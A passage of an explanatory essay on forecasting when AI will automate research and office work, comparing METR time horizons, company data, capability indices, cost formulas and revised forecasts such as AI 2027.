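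Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Tom Davidson, who also studies how AI might speed up its own development, was less sure. His *Updates from METR report* (2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages: better AI provides more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The METR report made him much more confident in the first stage, because a moderate rise in capability had produced a large rise in useful labour.

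Davidson found the second stage less convincing. Some economists expect a shortage of computation for experiments to cancel nearly all the benefit of extra labour. A doubled pace rules out the strongest version of that view, but the shortage could still take effect later, as labour becomes more plentiful. Davidson concluded that full automation of AI research was closer than he had thought, but that the evidence for runaway acceleration afterwards was far from overwhelming. Even without runaway acceleration, he expects progress to become two to three times faster once AI research is automated.

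### Google's figures

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no such acceleration. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that, although AI wrote most of the code, people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

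Google and Anthropic may both be right about themselves, since one company can automate its research sooner than another. The answer also depends on what is counted, because writing code faster shortens a project only if coding was delaying it. Google's position may also have changed quickly, or its leaders may disagree. The News International (2026) reported in late November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building later AI models a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

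A test of research ability gives some reason for caution about Anthropic as well. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to discover a new training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's gain, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. The test covered only one technique, and AI may speed up research a great deal by running experiments while people supply the ideas. But Kokotajlo's argument for ever faster growth depends on AI taking over more and more of the research, including supplying the ideas.

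### How earlier forecasts turned out

Ngo's post listed things he thought neural networks would more likely than not be able to do by the end of 2025, and the list had a mixed record. He expected AI to design, code and distribute simple apps by itself, which fits the five-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.5. He also expected it to beat anyone at any computer task that takes an office worker ten minutes. That was almost certainly too optimistic, because in July 2025 the 50% horizon on visual computer use was only about two minutes.

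Ngo expected people to remain better at following a plan over several days and at making scientific breakthroughs, including new theorems. Both predictions held at the end of 2025, but the part about theorems was out of date within months. Whether other predictions held, such as the one about writing "publishable" books, depends on who is judging. Ngo expected most of his predictions to come true in about two years, but allowed 2.75 because other people would apply different standards.

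Ngo's guess about the growth rate was more accurate than the list. He guessed that the horizon would double every 5.4 months, and METR's horizon doubled about every four and a half to five months between GPT-4's release in 2023 and late 2026, when it reached a working week. That is close for a guess made two years before METR published its trend, but it doesn't confirm his forecast for t-AGI, which has to cover most cognitive work.

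Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows how hard it is to judge a forecast early. In January, the trend since 2019 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra set her median higher, at 24 hours, because recent growth might be faster. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In March, after METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6, she guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

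The November figure of about 40 hours is close to the top of the range Cotra gave in January, but less than half of her revised guess in March. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would not pass 100 hours until the spring of 2027. The comparison with her forecasts is rough because METR changed its tasks during the year. Still, she seems to have overcorrected, partly because of an estimate for Opus 4.6 that was probably too high.

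Ryan Greenblatt also revised his views in the direction of the latest news. In 2025 he wrote for Redwood Research that 80% success on month-long tasks by the start of 2028 seemed unlikely. METR's usual ratio suggests that the best 80% horizon in November 2026 was seven to ten hours. If so, a steady trend would reach a month between February and April 2028, close enough to his date that small measurement errors would determine whether his forecast was right. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

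### Revisions to *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* described AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's new model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind that scenario, in large part because the group now expected less help from AI along the way.

Two months later, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75%. At 65%, the events that the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, after METR's revised suite and new models showed faster growth. By August, the group's forecasts had moved only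 slightly earlier.

The METR assessment changed the forecasts far more. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that it implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of the original scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. They all now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company will be able to replace its human researchers with AI in 2027 and get better results than the best human team would. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

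Several of the methods give a date in 2027, while a simple extrapolation of how much faster employees say they work gives mid-2028. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because most of them use data from Anthropic and some start from METR's estimate. If Anthropic's speed-up is 1.3 instead of 2, these forecasts will all be too early.

In a model where progress feeds on itself, even a modest correction to the present rate of growth can move the date by years, so these revisions aren't a sign of carelessness. Each revision since December 2025 has come with published reasons, so readers can see which measurement prompted it.

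The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives dates more than 20 years later. In April and May 2026, the institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions) said 2047.

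The panel answered before METR's assessment appeared, and its milestone isn't reached until AI can handle the slowest occupation, which could be years after software. But the *AI 2027* forecast covers all white-collar work, which is nearly as broad, so the wording of the question can't explain a difference of two decades. Starting from a 40-hour horizon, the milestone would arrive as late as 2050 only if growth in software slows a great deal or progress in much of the remaining work lags far behind it.

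## What forecasters would need to track instead

Forecasts made in 2026 of when AI will be able to do nearly all office work range from 2027 to about 2050. Forecasters disagree about how fast time horizons will grow, how far AI's performance on real work lags behind its performance on tests, and whether AI is speeding up its own development. No single measure of how close AI is to human level can settle these disagreements. Researchers can measure most of these quantities separately, though each measurement is prone to different errors.

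### Getting more out of the tests

A 50% horizon is one point on a success curve, and the rest of the curve is just as useful. Nguyen and Fithian plot each system's estimated chance of success on tasks of seven lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, against its release date. A manager who needs an 80% chance of success on four-hour tasks can look up when a system first reached it. The lines for four-minute and 15-minute tasks nearly touch, which suggests a flat stretch in the success curve between two minutes and half an hour. The chart is harder to read than METR's because its vertical axis shows log-odds, so the step from 80% to 99% is more than twice as tall as the step from 50% to 80%. It also can't give trustworthy lines at very high reliability without thousands more tasks.

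Forecasters would also need to track whether the doubling time is changing. Epoch AI fits several curves to past results, including a straight line and a hyperbola (which reaches infinity at a finite date), and checks how well each predicts results it hasn't seen, which is a fairer test than how well each fits the past. But different measures can give different dates for the same change. Epoch AI finds that progress on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) sped up by 90% in April 2024, while growth in METR's horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. Because these dates are six months apart, forecasters using these measures are unlikely to spot a new acceleration promptly.

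OpenAI's data on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, recently broke from their earlier trend, but the ECI and METR's capability index did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR hypothesizes that the measures diverged because models differ in how well they use additional output. If so, a model could get much better at predicting text without finishing much longer tasks, and a forecaster who tracked only perplexity would wrongly expect a similar jump in the length of tasks it can finish.

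Forecasters also need results on messy tasks, along with how long those tasks take humans, to compare with results on tasks a program can score. If the gap between the two time horizons widens, AI progress in software becomes less useful for predicting progress in other jobs.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 report in which six models attempted real tasks from the organisation. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the two highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such a standard depends on the employer, and a pass-or-fail result doesn't distinguish a model that just misses it from one that fails badly. The trend in models' scores on these tasks would be more useful to forecasters.

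### Getting more out of real work

Companies can estimate field horizons from records of what their staff delegate. OpenAI also reports whether a person stepped in, but knowing how long they spent would be more useful. An agent that does a six-hour job with two corrections saves its user nearly six hours if each correction takes five minutes, but only about four if each takes an hour.

These records are hard to compare over time because people change what they delegate. A company could avoid this by giving every new model the same sample of old tasks. METR has piloted something similar with people using the models. *Notas de investigación*, a Spanish edition of its research notes, describes a November 2026 experiment that randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of their own time to speed up the same model-training program. Since the task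 is fixed, a difference between the groups must come from the models or from chance. But one task represents very little of a researcher's job, and this one is unusually easy to check.

The pace of AI research matters most for long-range forecasts. OpenAI sorts its measures into inputs, process and outputs, and the inputs are the easiest to count. OpenAI reported in September that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Among researchers running experiments, the number of experiments per person was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. Researchers were also posting fewer questions on one of the main internal channels for technical help.

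None of this measures progress directly. OpenAI points out that its computing power had grown too, and that the work AI can't do will take up more of the researchers' time and slow the rest. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Outputs, such as each new model's abilities, measure progress more directly, but they arrive late and can reflect extra computing power as well as better research.

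Safety decisions can also mislead forecasters who track only one group of models. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models because they might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop, so the total barely changed.

### Cost against a person's wage

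METR's horizon says little about whether using the AI is worth the money. Suppose a job takes a person t hours at a wage of w per hour. The AI's attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and a person needs v hours to check the result. If the person does the job after a failure, delegating it saves money when

c < w · (p·t − v)

In one example, a job takes a person eight hours at a wage of $100 an hour, and checking an AI's attempt takes one hour. With a 50% chance of success, the attempt is worth making if it costs less than $300. At 25% the limit drops to $100, so halving the success rate cuts the most an employer should pay by two thirds. At 12.5% the attempt isn't worth making even if it is free.

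In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that AI can do at ten times the affordable price would become affordable in about 11 months, so cost would delay the effects of a new ability but not prevent them.

Rates of decline vary widely around the average. According to Epoch AI, the price of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which prices fell between tenfold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another in which they fell about 24-fold a year on one mathematics test and threefold on a second. A forecaster should use the rate for work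 similar to the job in question, if there is one.

Spending on AI can also rise while the price of existing abilities falls. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports daily use of up to $23,000. This suggests the researchers find agents useful, but it is weak evidence that the agents are worth the price, since the researchers don't pay for them personally.

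### Learning on the job

METR's tests start every run afresh, so they can't measure whether a system gets better at a job by doing it for a month. People gain a great deal from that kind of experience. In METR's small experiment on its own software, newcomers took five to 18 times as long as staff who knew the code. If an AI could gain as much, its horizon on a familiar project would grow by a similar factor, equivalent to eight to 15 months of general progress at 3.6 months per doubling.

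To test directly whether a system learns on the job, testers would give it a stream of related tasks from one workplace for several weeks. They would compare its results in the last week with those of a fresh copy doing the same tasks, and with a new employee's progress over the same period. The fresh copy is essential because the last week's tasks may be easier than the earlier ones. Testers would also have to keep the underlying model fixed, or they might mistake an upgrade for learning. A system that keeps good notes may pass without any change to the model itself, which is fine for an employer as long as the notes still help when the work changes.

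### Pooling many benchmarks into one index

Tracking seven or more quantities takes a lot of work, which is part of the appeal of a capability index. Epoch AI built the ECI because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, too soon to show a long trend. The index combines old and new benchmarks through the models they share. If an old model and a middling one were both scored on an easy benchmark, and the middling one and a new one were both scored on a hard benchmark, the middling model's scores on both make it possible to compare the other two.

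The method is item-response theory, which Nguyen and Fithian also used on METR's tasks, but the ECI treats each benchmark as one item. Lewis gives its formula for the expected score of model m on benchmark b:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's discrimination, meaning how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores. If α is 1, a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, and 88% on one whose difficulty is two points lower.

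Capability estimates get worse near the top of a benchmark. An error of two percentage points in a score shifts the estimated capability about five times as far at 95% as at 50%, because the curve of score against capability is much flatter near the top. Pooling benchmarks helps only if some of them are still hard for the newest models.

The numbers on the index have no unit. According to Lewis, GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150 because Epoch AI changed the scale. Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own an abstract number, and publishes curves that convert it into the expected score on each benchmark. The curves are useful for comparing models, but an employer can't tell from them how long a task to delegate.

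To convert an ECI score into a METR horizon, forecasters take models that have both and fit a line relating the score to the logarithm of the horizon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scoring 140 has a horizon of one hour and a model scoring 150 has a horizon of four hours. The horizon then doubles every five points, so a model scoring 165 would have a horizon of 32 hours. But if each doubling above 150 takes four points, that model's horizon would be 54 hours, and if each takes six points, it would be 23 hours. The conversion is least reliable for the newest models, which are the ones forecasters need it for. Naam's converted horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success was roughly three to four times the horizon implied by METR's November tests.

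### Does any vertical axis mean anything?

Lewis argues that no chart of AI capability has a meaningful vertical axis. On the ECI, the distance between two models depends on the choice of a logistic curve, and other curves can fit the scores about as well. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem because the broad trend would look much the same with another curve.

The more serious problem is that people design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. If new benchmarks separate models more sharply than old ones, an index can accelerate even when models improve at a steady rate. The formula can correct for this only if every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from shifting and stretching, which Lewis doubts. Benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones, and many test reasoning, which newer models are especially good at.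 This could account for some of the ECI's acceleration in 2024.

METR's horizons may share the flaw. Growth on METR's suite sped up at about the time the best models had mastered tasks that take a few seconds and moved on to longer ones. Longer tasks should show larger differences between models because mistakes accumulate over many steps. Lewis calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive. If it is right, the ECI and METR's horizons agree about 2024 partly because both are distorted in the same way.

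Hours are at least a natural unit, but Lewis shows that treating them as a measure of capability gives absurd results. In the figures Lewis uses, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had 719. If hours measured capability, the 426-minute gain between those two versions would be a bigger advance than all the progress in computing up to Opus 4.5.

Nguyen and Fithian give the best reply, describing how to tie ability to something outside the test. They estimate how a task's difficulty depends on how long it takes humans, then convert a system's ability into the task length at which it has an even chance of succeeding. This predicts that the system will succeed on half the tasks of that length. Anyone with new tasks of the same kind can check the prediction, which can be right even if nobody ever defines a unit of capability.

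This works only where human time predicts success. METR found a low correlation on video understanding, for example, so a time horizon there would mean little. Accepting the reply also means giving up any claim about how big an advance was. Forecasting when AI will reliably do month-long projects doesn't require such a claim, but the estimate that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast does. The published evidence for that estimate comes mainly from a version of the ECI, and "twice as fast" is meaningful only if every point on that index represents the same amount of progress.

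Lewis similarly advises replacing questions about AI in general with specific ones. If a broad measure is needed, Lewis thinks money is the least bad, because what people will pay for a better model shows what it is worth to them.

### The signs somebody listed in 2025

Early in 2025, *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* described a slow path and a fast path for AI and listed signs that would tell them apart. It defined AGI as AI that can replace people at more than 95% of economic activity, at a competitive cost. On the slow path, nothing transformative has happened by 2035, while on the fast path, reaching AGI before the end of 2028 would still take a lot of luck. The post predicted that on the fast path, many of the signs would show major progress in 2025 and nearly all of them would in 2026.

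Several have clearly appeared. Reasoning models have kept improving at mathematics and programming, agents can follow a plan for many hours, and researchers at OpenAI delegate longer tasks than they used to. Spending has also grown geometrically. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

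Other signs from the post have appeared only partly or not at all. One was that the training methods that worked for mathematics would extend to tasks without clear right answers, but METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed were useful. Another was AI that adapts to a workplace as a new hire would, and Epoch's test suggests that this hasn't happened. Silly mistakes have become rarer but still occur. The post also predicted at least one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models, probably including continuous learning, such as getting better at selling a product over 500 sales pitches. The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem shared notes and plans, which go some way towards this, but these helped within one project and don't show that a system improves with experience.

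This mixture is hard to interpret because it partly fits both paths. On the slow path, AI would excel at neat, checkable problems and stall elsewhere. The fast path includes an "awkward intermediate period" with much the same pattern, which would end when AI-assisted researchers find a way past the obstacles. The evidence on task length does count against the slow path, on which AI would find problems that take people more than a few hours especially hard.

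The post called the speed-up of AI research the most important question and expressed doubt that outsiders could see it. On the slow path, AI doubles the pace of the researchers' own work. METR estimates a doubling in the pace of overall progress at Anthropic, which probably requires a much larger speed-up of the researchers' own work.

### One forecast from start to finish

The following forecast is an illustration, and its starting point is an assumption. The milestone is month-long projects, or 167 hours of human work, at 80% success. The best systems start with an 80% horizon of five hours on tests, a little below the seven to ten hours that METR's November results suggest. If M is the length of the milestone, H the test horizon, L the factor by which real work lags behind tests, and D the doubling time, the wait is

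D · log₂(M · L / H)

On tests alone there is no lag, so L is 1. Going from five hours to 167 takes about five doublings, or 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling, which runs from November 2026 to May 2028.

At Naam's lower ratio of 33, a test horizon of five hours corresponds to a field horizon of nine minutes on real work. The field horizon needs another five doublings to catch up, which moves the date to late 2029. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

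| Assumptions | Months to the milestone |
|---|---|
| Tests only | 18 |
| Real work, lag of 33 | 36 |
| Same, but starting from a test horizon of 10 hours | 33 |
| Same, but a lag of 133 | 44 |
| Same, but 50% success instead of 80% | 25 |
| Same, but each doubling 10% shorter than the last | 24 |
| Same, but each doubling 10% longer than the last | 58 |
| Same, but seven months per doubling | 71 |

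The 50% row uses a test horizon of 25 hours and a lag of 18, the ratio between METR's and OpenAI's figures for October.

The date depends most on the doubling time. At seven months per doubling, the wait is nearly six years, and the milestone arrives in late 2032. The doubling time multiplies the logarithm in the formula, while the starting horizon, the lag and the length of the milestone are all inside it, so getting one of those three wrong by a factor of two shifts the date by only 3.6 months. Whether the lag is 33 or 133 therefore matters less than it seems to, as long as the lag stays constant.

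OpenAI's figures imply that its 80% field horizon grew only from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, a doubling time of nearly two years. At that rate, ten doublings would take about 20 years. Both estimates come from extending a curve well beyond its data, so 20 years is a poor forecast. But the calculation shows that this forecast depends more on the growth rate of the field horizon, about which very little is known, than on anything on METR's chart.

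Field horizons should be easier to measure for a while. After a year, the 80% test horizon would be 50 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months and 16 hours if it doubled every seven. Telling these apart requires many very long tasks. The corresponding field horizons would be about 90 minutes and 30 minutes, and every office has plenty of tasks that short. A company willing to screen out the impossible ones could tell within a year which doubling time was closer.

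### What stays hard to measure

Eventually somebody will have to test month-long tasks directly. Suppose METR wanted four successful human timings for each of 20 such tasks, and half the attempts failed after a full month. It would need 160 attempts and nearly 27,000 hours of skilled work, more than ten times the hours that went into its 2025 paper. During the month each attempt takes, the best AI horizon would grow by about a fifth. The person being timed would also know the project well by the fourth week, so the timing would no longer show how long a newcomer takes. Expert estimates take far less work, but they can easily be wrong by a factor of four.

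Forecasters outside the companies also see the best models late. If a company keeps a model to itself for six months, and horizons double every 3.6 months, public tests understate the longest horizon by a factor of about three. In the worked forecast, that delay shifts the milestone date by six months and could entirely hide a recent change in the doubling time.

OpenAI argues that the law should require AI companies to publicly track how close they are to AI that improves itself. Naam wants the companies to compete over how much they publish, and calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible. But publishing details that help other developers is a problem if the worry is that AI is already moving too fast. Giving the details only to auditors would reduce that problem, but outside forecasters would then have to rely on the auditors' judgment. METR's report on Anthropic includes a table of the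 important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what was left out.
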